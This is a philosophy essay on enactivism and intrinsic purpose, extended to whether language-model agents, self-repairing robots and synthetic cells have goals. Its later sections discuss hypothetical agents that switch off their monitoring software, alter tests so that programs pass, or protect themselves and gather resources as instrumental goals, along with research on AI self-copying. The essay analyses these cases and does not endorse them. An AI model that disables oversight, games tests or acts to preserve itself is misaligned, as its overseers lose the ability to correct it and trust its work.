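Villalobos and Ward wanted cognitive scientists to take experience into account. They proposed finding a place for it in Maturana's theory without giving every organism a nascent concern for its own survival. Maturana had already written about experience, often in connection with colour. In a passage from *The Tree of Knowledge* quoted in The Marginalian (2026), he and Varela write that the experience of colour "corresponds to a specific pattern of states of activity in the nervous system". The structure of the nervous system determines the pattern.

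Coloured shadows are a good illustration. Suppose a red lamp and a white lamp shine on the same wall, and a hand blocks only the red light. The hand's shadow receives only white light, yet it looks bluish green. To explain the colour, we have to consider what happens in the viewer as well as at the wall.

A scientist who works this way can begin with what people report, look for the nervous system states that go with it, and then ask whether a monkey has similar states. She never has to assume that the person or the monkey is striving to stay alive. She cannot extend the comparison to a bacterium, because it has no nervous system.

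This approach also depends on an inference, from similar structure to similar experience. *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) holds that neither Jonas's inference nor Maturana's solves the problem, and recommends analysing our basic experience of being alive instead. Villalobos later conceded that autopoietic theory "helps very little to overcome the Cartesian division between mind and body". So the alternative doesn't explain why there is experience at all. Its inference is still safer than Jonas's, because it goes only from one nervous system to another.

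### The lizard by the roadside

The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras accused Jonas of projection some years before Villalobos and Ward did. As Barbaras read him, Jonas first identifies life by the outward process of metabolism and then attributes an inner life to it, although nothing in that process justifies this. Hverven and Netland concede that some of Jonas's passages invite the criticism. They also concede that Weber, Varela and Thompson repeat the problem when they make it sound as though we look inside ourselves first and only then turn to others.

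They find a better argument elsewhere in Jonas. In a 1969 essay, he denied that we know other minds by analogy with our own. He thought that people come to know their own minds only through dealing with other people, so they have no private knowledge to project onto others. He added that animals recognize greed or aggression in the eyes or posture of other creatures, including those of other species.

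Jonas's *Organism and Freedom*, which publishers rejected in his lifetime and which came out only in 2016, has more everyday examples. If we can't tell whether a lizard by the roadside is alive, we may tickle it with a stalk of grass to see whether it moves. To find out whether a sapling has survived planting, we watch for some days to see whether it grows. On Hverven and Netland's reading, we experience living things as active in such encounters before we have any theory of metabolism, and we later use the theory to identify which things are active in this way.

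Kee makes a similar point about animals. Many phenomenologists hold that we perceive another animal as having a mind, without inferring it from how the body moves. This seems true of how people deal with dogs and babies, and it answers the objection that we always argue by analogy. But the people who watched Heider and Simmel's triangles also saw the chase directly, so we can perceive a purpose without inferring it and still be mistaken.

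Hverven and Netland admit that we sometimes mistake lifeless things for living ones, but they say that a closer look usually corrects the mistake. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water and at first suspected that the movement had to do with life. He then found that powdered glass and rock jiggled too. His closer look was an experiment of the kind a detached observer can perform.

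The grass stalk also tests whether something is alive, not whether it has purposes. A twitch shows that the lizard is alive, and we may well see it as an attempt to get away. Growth shows that the sapling is alive, but hardly anyone sees the growth as an attempt at something. A few pages later, Jonas says that we observe the lizard's motions but not its sensing, which we know about only from within ourselves. Hverven and Netland acknowledge that this is a problem for their interpretation.

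### From chimpanzees to single cells

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a chimpanzee named Tschego who was trying to reach a banana outside her cage. After many failures she sat down quietly. Her eyes wandered, then settled on a small tree lying behind her. Suddenly she seized it, broke off a branch and used it to pull the banana in. Köhler distinguished this from finding a solution by trial and error. Merleau-Ponty said that chimpanzees who do such things give objects a new meaning. Kee argues that no observer can make sense of what Tschego did without describing how the situation changed for her.

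That may be too strong, since a sceptic would want to know how often Tschego had used sticks before. But comparing her with a human being leads us to expect that she would try another long object if the branch broke, and that she would stop once she had the banana. Her brain is also much like ours, and our own experience of purpose seems to depend on our brains. So our experience is reasonable evidence about her, though observers have to check what it suggests against what she does.

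Kee wants enactivists to start with animals like Tschego and work outwards, rather than start with bacteria. He would reserve the term "sense-making" for sentient animals, which have some experience of their own, though he doesn't say exactly where sentience stops. To support this restriction, he cites Merleau-Ponty, whose examples in *The Structure of Behavior* all come from animals with central nervous systems. Merleau-Ponty later called it an "error of biologists" to explain single-celled creatures with categories from human behaviour.

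Thompson denies that single cells are sentient but still describes their point of view in terms that phenomenologists developed for experience. Kee thinks the terms lose their meaning when used this way. Even if chemists needed concepts from outside physics to describe a molecule, he argues, it wouldn't follow that the molecule has a perspective on its surroundings. Similarly, biologists may need to say that things go better or worse for a bacterium without needing to describe anything from its point of view.

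Kee leaves open that a bacterium has a purpose of its own without experiencing anything, much as Aristotle believed that plants have ends. This seems the most sensible version of the enactivist position, but it gives up the support that Jonas was meant to provide, because if a bacterium experiences nothing, our own experience of striving is not a sample of what goes on in it. Anyone who believes it has a purpose needs another argument, perhaps one from the organization of the cell.

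Jonas would rather have said that the bacterium has very little of what we have. He suggested that "man is after all the measure of all things", and that we understand other beings by starting from ourselves and subtracting. Hverven and Netland object that subtracting leaves out everything that other creatures do and we don't, such as an eagle's flight, which isn't a lesser kind of walking.

The method of subtraction also gives no reason to stop at the cell. Jonas continues it down to "bare elementary matter", but he says inwardness begins with life and metabolism, and nothing in our experience supports drawing the line there. If a steady turnover of matter were enough for a trace of inner life, a candle flame should have one too. Jonas would have to exclude the flame by comparing how flames and cells work, which an outside observer can do just as well.

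### A philosophy of nature

Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio suggest a different way out of the choice that Villalobos and Ward offered. In *Putting Down the Revolt* they propose, following the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, that enactivism is better understood as a philosophy of nature than as a rival research programme. It would then serve to fit scientific questions into a coherent picture of the world. They see no sign of a revolution against cognitivism, the view that minds work by processing representations, because cognitivists keep finding new problems and solving them.

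One of Meyer and Brancazio's examples bears on Jonas because it concerns whether we infer or perceive what others have in mind. In the false-belief test, a child watches a doll put down a toy and leave. A second doll moves the toy. When the first doll comes back, the experimenter asks the child where that doll will look for the toy. Children under four usually name the new place, and older children name the old one. Cognitivists conclude that the younger children can't yet infer what somebody else believes. Enactivists reply that even young children perceive other people's feelings and intentions directly, and that the test measures the later skill of giving reasons for what people do. Meyer and Brancazio think that both explanations fit the results, and that people prefer whichever matches their existing commitments.

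If enactivism is a philosophy of nature, the charge of breaking scientific rules is much weaker. But enactivists could then no longer claim that biology has established purpose in cells. They would have to recommend the idea as part of an attractive overall picture, and a picture in which purposes begin with nervous systems might be just as coherent. Many enactivists won't want to choose between a philosophy of nature and a research programme. De Jesus (2022), in *Enacting Enaction-Enaction Enacted*, observes that some people pursue enactivism as the first and others as the second, while Thompson does both at once.

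In *Utopian and Scientific Enactivism*, Ward (2023) responds to a paper in which Meyer and Brancazio separate enactivists' "utopian" project of picturing the mind's place in nature from their practical contributions to science. He agrees that enactivists should keep the two apart for now but doubts that they can do so permanently. Scientists who study the mind have to begin with some grasp of what experience is like, and their results gradually change how people understand their own experience. On his "more enactivist days", Ward writes, he is convinced that no other naturalist understanding of the mind could work.

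This view is more sympathetic to enactivism than one might expect from Ward, who co-wrote the 2016 article, but it doesn't commit Ward to the claim that bacteria have purposes. If science can change how we understand our own experience, it can also change what we think that experience tells us about other things. People who felt sure that a swimming cell was striving as they do might learn how its receptors and motors work and decide that they had been mistaken.

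## What follows for goals in artificial systems

*E. coli* makes its own parts, regulates its chemistry and swims towards food, so we can't learn which of these matters for purpose by studying it alone. Engineers and chemists can build systems that do some of these things without the others, which lets us see which ones each theory requires. Whether such systems have goals also matters in practice, because people now give long tasks to machines that plan and act with little supervision.

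Three systems are useful to compare. The first is a language-model agent, a program built around a large language model. Given a task in words, it runs commands on a computer, reads the output and chooses what to do next. The second is a robot that finds its own charger when its battery runs low and replaces worn parts with spares from a shelf. The third is a synthetic cell, which makes its own enzymes and membrane after chemists assemble it from non-living ingredients. Language-model agents are in everyday use, but nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, as López-Díaz and Gershenson note in *A Matter of Time* (2026).

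Here is how each theory would answer the question of whether these systems have goals of their own:

| Theory | Language-model agent | Robot that recharges and repairs itself | Synthetic cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationism | Only under a description | Only under a description | Only under a description |
| Autopoiesis alone | No | No, because a factory makes its parts | Yes |
| Autopoiesis with adaptivity | No | No, although it regulates itself | Yes, if it counteracts a drift towards breakdown |
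| Closure of constraints | No, as agents now work | Perhaps, if its parts repair one another | Yes |

### The reasons for the verdicts

To a deflationist, the three systems are alike. The present structure of each determines what it does next, and saying that the robot is looking for its charger, or the cell for sugar, is a convenient way for an observer to describe this. Such a description may be more useful for the agent than for the cell, because it's very hard to predict what an agent will do without mentioning its task, but that doesn't make the goal any more the agent's own.

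If purpose comes from self-production, the agent has none. Factories make its chips. Its developers fixed its weights, the numbers its responses depend on, by training it before it began the task. An agent might write code for training a better model, but it would be helping to produce a successor, not itself. The robot comes closer because it puts itself back together.

But the line between fitting parts and making them isn't sharp. People can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food, yet nobody concludes that they don't produce themselves. A robot that cast its own gears from scrap metal would make more of itself than one that took gears off a shelf. If it also made its own chips and casing, it would meet nearly all of Maturana and Varela's definition, since the definition mentions components and a boundary but not carbon or water. The difference between fitting parts and making them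 therefore doesn't show that no robot could ever have a purpose of its own.

The synthetic cell has purposes of its own even if the chemists built it to produce a drug, since an extrinsic purpose doesn't exclude an intrinsic one. Farmers breed cows for milk, for example, but things can still be good or bad for the cow.

If adaptivity is required, a cell has to do more than produce itself. A cell that made all its own parts but did nothing as its energy ran down would meet Maturana and Varela's definition but fail Di Paolo's. The robot responds when its battery runs low, but on Di Paolo's account a system's own activity has to produce the limit it avoids, and the robot's doesn't. The robot is still a harder case than the thermostat, because an empty battery stops it whatever its owner prefers. Enactivists can reply that the robot only stops and will work again when somebody charges it, whereas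 a cell without energy falls apart. But a dormant bacterial spore can also sit inactive for years and revive, so falling apart can't be the whole difference.

Surprisingly, the closure of constraints account may imply that a robot can have purposes. Suppose the robot has two arms, and each can replace worn joints in the other. Each arm then channels the process that repairs the other and changes little while doing so. This seems to satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure, at least for the arms. Mossio and Bich accept that any closed system has purposes, so they would have to accept that this one does or add a condition, perhaps that the system must make its parts as well as fit them.

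An AI agent doesn't maintain its weights or the computers it runs on, but that could change. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) mentions research on whether AI systems could copy themselves and keep a network of copies going. If an agent rented new servers and copied its weights onto them before the old ones failed, its weights would guide the process that preserved them. The agent would still rely on chips that others had made, much as a virus relies on the machinery of the cell it infects.

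### Standards from outside

Enactivists usually deny that today's AI has goals of its own, because its standards of success come from outside. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria it uses are its own. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward.

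A program that learns to label photographs from human-labelled examples has no way to check whether a new label is right, and people decided what "right" means. A heating controller does evaluate itself, since it continuously compares the temperature with a target, but somebody chose the target. A reinforcement learner can also register that a move was bad because of what it led to twenty moves later, but its designers wrote the formula for the reward. Some researchers reward a system for getting better at predicting its surroundings, which makes it explore without further instructions, but the researchers still decided to reward exploration.

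Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the photograph labeller because they think these models can't evaluate their outputs without external signals. This grouping no longer fits the agents in use. An agent that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and rewrite it. The failed run is an external signal, but animals also use external signals, such as the taste of bad food. Developers also train agents extensively with reinforcement learning, so agents now belong with the systems that evaluate their own behaviour by criteria that people chose.

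But it isn't obvious why the origin of a criterion should matter so much. A child who learns chess from her father gets the rules and the idea of winning from him, and she may soon want to win more than he does. Natural selection set the sensitivity of a bacterium's receptors. Enactivists need to show a difference in what happens to organisms and artificial agents now. A bacterium that fails to find food soon dies, but an agent that fails at a task is in no worse condition afterwards. During training, failure does change the agent's weights, making similar behaviour less likely. But this is more like selection among behaviours than an injury, since there is a working model before and after.

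Engineers could try to give a machine something to lose. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways of making machines monitor and regulate their own condition, as animals do with hunger and body temperature. The machine tracks variables such as energy, heat and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. In one simple version, the reward at each moment is:

- r = r_task − λc

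r_task is the reward for doing the job, c is the penalty for leaving the preferred ranges, and λ is the weight given to that penalty. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel now or 6 for delivering it after recharging. Delivering now would take its battery 10 percentage points below the preferred range. If c is 1 for each percentage point below the range and λ is 0.5, delivering now is worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than 6, so the robot does better to recharge first. The machine's condition can also change how it chooses. A robot short of energy might take fewer risks, or it might explore more widely, like the simulated bacteria that kept travelling when hungry.

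Candia-Rivera suggests that such a design may stop success at the task from making up for serious internal damage. Subtracting a penalty doesn't guarantee this by itself. If the parcel were worth 12 points, delivering it at once would be worth 7, so the robot would run its battery down. Only a penalty that grew without limit would always outweigh the reward. If an engineer set λ to zero, the robot would ignore its battery. Candia-Rivera doesn't claim to have given machines a stake in anything, and says that embodied AI acts "without genuine concern".

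An engineer's ability to turn off the regulation doesn't settle whether the robot has goals of its own. A surgeon can make a rat stop eating by damaging a small region of its brain, but food is still good for the rat, which starves without it. The rat's need for food therefore doesn't depend on its tendency to look for it. An enactivist has to say what the robot would lose if its regulation stopped. Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest that the agent might maintain its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence. If learned competence counts, a program without a body could have something to maintain.

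Di Paolo, writing about robots, put the enactivist objection more simply when he said that acting scared is not being scared. People may feel sorry for a robot designed to back away from loud noises and hide under a table, even if nothing in the robot is at risk. Di Paolo had earlier simulated robots that steered towards a light, and the connections in their artificial nervous systems changed whenever a neuron's activity left a set range. When he swapped their left and right light sensors, they went the wrong way at first, but many eventually recovered without having been prepared for the swap. This looks like adaptivity, but he had chosen the range, and leaving it didn't threaten the robot's existence.

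His remark about fear is surely right as a warning against judging by behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that a lack of self-production explains why the seemingly frightened robot isn't scared. A bacterium produces itself and is constantly at risk, yet few enactivists would say that it is scared. Perhaps being scared requires a brain or some kind of experience, in which case a robot could lack fear for reasons unrelated to self-production.

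### A Turing machine that meets the criteria

Thompson contrasts living things with an automatic bank machine, which he says is "determined and controlled from the outside". Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that even a very simple computer need not fit this description. Their example is a physical Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads, erases and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936 to define computing precisely. Enactivists commonly require closure, self-determination and precariousness for autonomy, and Villalobos and Dewhurst consider each in turn.

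Villalobos and Dewhurst explain closure with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the radiator never affects what the sensor registers, and the system is open. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air around the sensor, and the system is closed. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so they treat the tape as the machine's surroundings and not as one of its parts. The machine and its tape form a closed loop because what the head reads determines what it writes and where it moves, and this determines what it reads next. An open version would read one tape and write on another.

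Self-determination is even easier for a Turing machine to satisfy, because it is what Maturana calls structural determinism, which is true of every physical system. A "0" on the tape triggers a change, but the machine's make-up determines which one. The same "0" may lead one machine to write "1" and move up, and another to leave the symbol alone and move down.

A language model also passes both tests. It adds each word it produces to the text it processes before producing the next, so its output becomes part of its input, much as the tape returns to the head. Models trained differently also respond differently to the same sentence.

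Precariousness is the serious obstacle for artificial systems. A process is precarious if it would stop without the other processes in its network. Engineers normally build computers to avoid this, so a wrong answer doesn't cut off the power. But Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more of it, so that its computing and its energy supply depend on each other. They say only that this machine would have some degree of precariousness, or something close to it, and they explicitly leave norms and purposes aside.

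So they haven't shown that a computer could have a purpose. The closure in their example is also a loop of sensing and acting rather than of production, since the head and the tape don't make each other. An enactivist can require closure of production, and most of the machine will then fail the test. But the argument does succeed against enactivists who think that computing as such excludes autonomy. If a machine that computes isn't autonomous, the reason must be how people build and maintain it.

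### Rosen's claim about computation

Robert Rosen thought that living organization itself was beyond computers. His model of an organism is a set of functions that produce one another. Metabolism, f, turns raw materials, a, into products, b. Repair, Φ, uses those products to make f again, and a further function, β, makes Φ:

- f(a) = b
- Φ(b) = f
- β(f) = Φ

Making β seems to require another function, which would itself have to be made, and so on forever. Rosen argued that, under certain mathematical conditions, b can do what β does. Everything that makes something in the organism then comes from within the organism. He called this closure to efficient causation, and held that no Turing machine could simulate a system with this property.

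Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, separate two parts of Rosen's view. His claim that an organism must generate the catalysts it needs is uncontroversial, but his claim about simulation has caused a long argument, most of it mathematical. *Closing the Loop* (2024) adds that people have often misunderstood the second claim, partly because Rosen's ideas changed over the years. In his best-known book he avoided the word "computable" and used "simulable" instead. He called a function simulable if a Turing machine, given any input to the function, would stop after finitely many steps with the correct output.

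Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered Rosen by writing such a closure in the lambda-calculus, a formal language that computers can run and in which functions can take functions as inputs and return them as results. Another version of the work, *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, concludes that nothing in principle prevents a computer model of closure. Circularity alone was unlikely to be an obstacle, since programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own complete text. The same work also raises the harder question of whether closure captures everything relevant about living things.

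Even if Rosen's argument is valid, enactivists may not be able to use it. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that the argument assumes a model of a living system can leave out change over time and the particular matter involved, both of which enactivists think are essential. This is awkward for Thompson, who used Rosen to question whether organisms are machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson try to repair the first omission by adding time to a related model, whose structures then act, decay and grow back at different speeds.

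Whether Rosen was right affects the table less than one might expect. If he was right, no program can fully simulate a cell, but that limit doesn't apply to a synthetic cell or a robot with a computer inside it, because neither is a simulation. If he was wrong, a program can simulate a cell perfectly and still not make a membrane. The philosopher John Searle made the same point by noting that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

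Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote Searle as part of a broader argument that computing is not enough for consciousness. They argue that whether a physical system computes depends partly on an observer, who decides which physical states count as which symbols and where the system's boundary lies. They think consciousness depends instead on self-organizing physical processes that rest on metabolism, though they allow that people might build an artificial system with such processes.

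This is very close to what Maturana said about purpose, and the same argument could be used against organisms. If computing is less than real because an observer chooses its boundary, a deflationist can ask who chose the organism's boundary. The best answer is probably the test of production that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, which shows that the cell has a boundary of its own but not yet that it has an aim.

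### Does agency need a living body?

Recent writers who start from biology disagree about how closely agency depends on life. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy, in which a system rebuilds the structures it depends on, from goal-directedness, in which it maintains what keeps it viable. They reserve "agency" for a goal-directed system that also anticipates, changing how it deals with its surroundings in light of what might happen. A language-model agent is good at something like anticipation, since it can plan for a command to fail before running it. But its plans aren't part of any process that rebuilds the agent, so on this account it lacks the more basic capacities of autonomy and goal-directedness.

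They accept the usual contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose but decline to use it alone to separate every organism from every possible machine. Huffermann (2025) is more explicit in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*. He argues that all living things are purposive and make sense of their surroundings, but that his definitions of agency and sense-making could also apply to self-organizing systems that aren't living individuals. Being alive would then be sufficient for having goals, but not necessary.

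This could happen through habits. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, ground goals in how an agent's skills and aims depend on one another, and count a failure of coordination among them as an error. They apply this to a well-known mistake in infants. A baby finds a toy several times at place A, watches somebody hide it at place B, and then reaches for A again. The mistake doesn't threaten the baby's survival. It counts as an error because the baby's established way of reaching clashes with its aim of getting the toy.

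This is a promising way to explain norms that survival doesn't explain, such as those in a kitten's play, and it doesn't obviously require metabolism. A robot whose skills supported one another might have such norms. A language-model agent also has something like skills that can clash, as when it alters a test so that a program passes, although its user wanted a program that works. But people lose a skill if they never practise it, whereas a model's weights stay the same even if nobody uses them. If a habit has to keep itself going to set a norm, the agent's skills don't set one.

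### If organisms have no goals either

Enactivists and deflationists can agree that a language-model agent has no goals of its own, but enactivists think it lacks something that a bacterium has, while deflationists think the bacterium lacks it too. So someone who says "it doesn't really want anything, it's only a machine" can't appeal to deflationism to set the agent apart from living things, which Maturana also considered machines.

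The two sides also differ about what could change their minds. If engineers built a robot that produced itself and responded to threats to its own existence, an enactivist should reconsider, but a deflationist of Villalobos and Ward's kind would see only a more complicated mechanism. No advance in engineering would change the deflationist verdict in the first row of the table. That makes deflationism stable, but it also means the view can't help us decide which machines deserve a second look.

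There may be an exception, because deflationists about cells don't have to be deflationists about people. Villalobos has suggested that mental states, and so purposes in the full sense, begin with language. On this proposal, a language model could have a better claim to real purposes than a bacterium, because it produces fluent language, even though it isn't alive. Villalobos could answer that taking part in a community of speakers involves more than producing suitable sentences, and children do learn to talk by living with other people. But language models now take part in many conversations, so he would have to say what they are missing without appealing to metabolism.

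### What behaviour can show

People usually judge goals from behaviour. If a chess program attacks the queen whenever it can, its opponent can predict its moves by treating it as wanting the queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It works regardless of where the goal came from.

In 2025, Tom Everitt, Cristina Garbacea and colleagues tried to measure such goal-directedness in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They asked how far a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it is given. Success at a task is a poor measure of this, because a model may fail through lack of ability even when it uses all the ability it has. They therefore estimated each model's ability from smaller subtasks and compared that with its performance on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out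 a plan.

Suppose two models have to build the tallest tower they can from a set of blocks, and random stacking gives 10 centimetres. Judging by its results on the subtasks, model A could reach 30 centimetres, but it builds only 25. That is 15 of a possible 20 centimetres above the random level, or 75 per cent. Model B could reach only 20 centimetres and does so, which gives 100 per cent. Model B is therefore more goal-directed, even though it builds the shorter tower.

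Everitt and his colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance. Prompts meant to motivate the model made only a moderate difference, and most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but the method still lets experimenters measure trying separately from succeeding. It doesn't distinguish intrinsic goals from extrinsic ones, because the experimenters set the goal and a good thermostat would score well on a suitable version of the test.

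Goals that nobody set are harder to study. Suppose an agent working on a long task interprets a routine instruction as permission to switch off the software that monitors it. Nobody meant the instruction that way or gave the agent a goal related to monitoring.

The agent could be described as aiming to finish its task and treating the monitoring as an obstacle, or as aiming to avoid oversight. An agent that only aims to finish its task should leave the monitoring alone when it isn't in the way, while one that aims to avoid oversight should sometimes weaken it even then. Investigators could vary the conditions to learn which goal best predicts the agent's behaviour, much as Adler varied the sugars to find out what attracted his bacteria. He learned a great deal about where they would swim without settling whether they had a purpose, and investigators could do the same with an agent.

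Goals that nobody set also make it harder to maintain that all of a machine's goals are extrinsic. Fourie compares AI systems to a bed, whose purpose is extrinsic. Its wood can burn or rot by nature, but nothing in the wood is directed at sleep. He argues that silicon likewise conducts electricity by nature, while training and use give the system its ends. But he also reviews research on systems that competently pursue a goal other than the one their training rewarded. Neither a maker nor a user chose that goal, so it isn't extrinsic in the way a bed's purpose is. It also isn't intrinsic in the enactivist sense, because the system's continued existence doesn't depend on it.

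Fourie offers two explanations for such behaviour, both from Aristotle. The first is hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be hard to cut wood, although nobody wants hardness for its own sake. Similarly, to complete a long task, an agent has to stay switched on and keep access to what it needs. An imposed goal can therefore lead a system to protect itself or gather resources. The second is accident, in which training, instructions and the computing environment happen to combine to produce behaviour that looks purposeful but that the imposed goal didn't require. Either could explain an agent that switched off its monitoring.

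He concludes that people should manage these tendencies as features of advanced AI rather than expect to eliminate them as faults. The argument only partly supports this. A condition is hypothetically necessary for a particular end in particular circumstances, so changing the end can remove the need. An agent with ten minutes to sort some files has much less use for extra resources than one that has to run a business for a year. Still, a machine can act in ways that keep it running without anyone giving it a wish to survive.

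The dispute about intrinsic purpose makes little difference to safety. A torpedo that homes in on a ship can sink it without benefiting from the explosion. If an agent weakens the monitoring that people rely on, they may miss a serious mistake, whether the agent wanted this, merely behaved as if it did, or misread an instruction. Deflationists and enactivists therefore have the same reason to predict what the agent will do next and to limit the damage.

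### Goals and interests

The dispute matters more when people ask what they owe to a system. Even if an agent works for hours towards a goal and resists interruption, interrupting it may not be bad for it. It can be bad for the agent only if things can be good or bad from the agent's own standpoint, which is what enactivists mean by an intrinsic norm. If enactivists are right, the order of the systems in the table is almost the reverse of their order by power to do harm. The synthetic cell has the best claim to interests and would probably be the easiest to control, while the language-model agent could do the most damage and would lose nothing by being switched off.

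But having an intrinsic goal may not be enough to give a being interests that people should respect. Washing your hands kills many bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them, even among people who believe that bacteria have purposes. Many philosophers think a being has such interests only if its life can feel good or bad. If they are right, and a bacterium can have purposes without experiencing anything, as Kee suggests it might, then a synthetic cell could have purposes and still lack these interests, as a thermostat does.

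A lack of self-production also wouldn't prove that a machine had no interests. If an artificial system could suffer, its suffering would matter even if a factory had made every part of it. Bishop and Nasuto doubt that computing alone could produce experience, but others disagree, and the four theories in the table weren't meant to settle that question. They may show that a language model doesn't maintain itself as a cell does, but anyone asking whether it can be harmed would still have to ask whether it feels anything.
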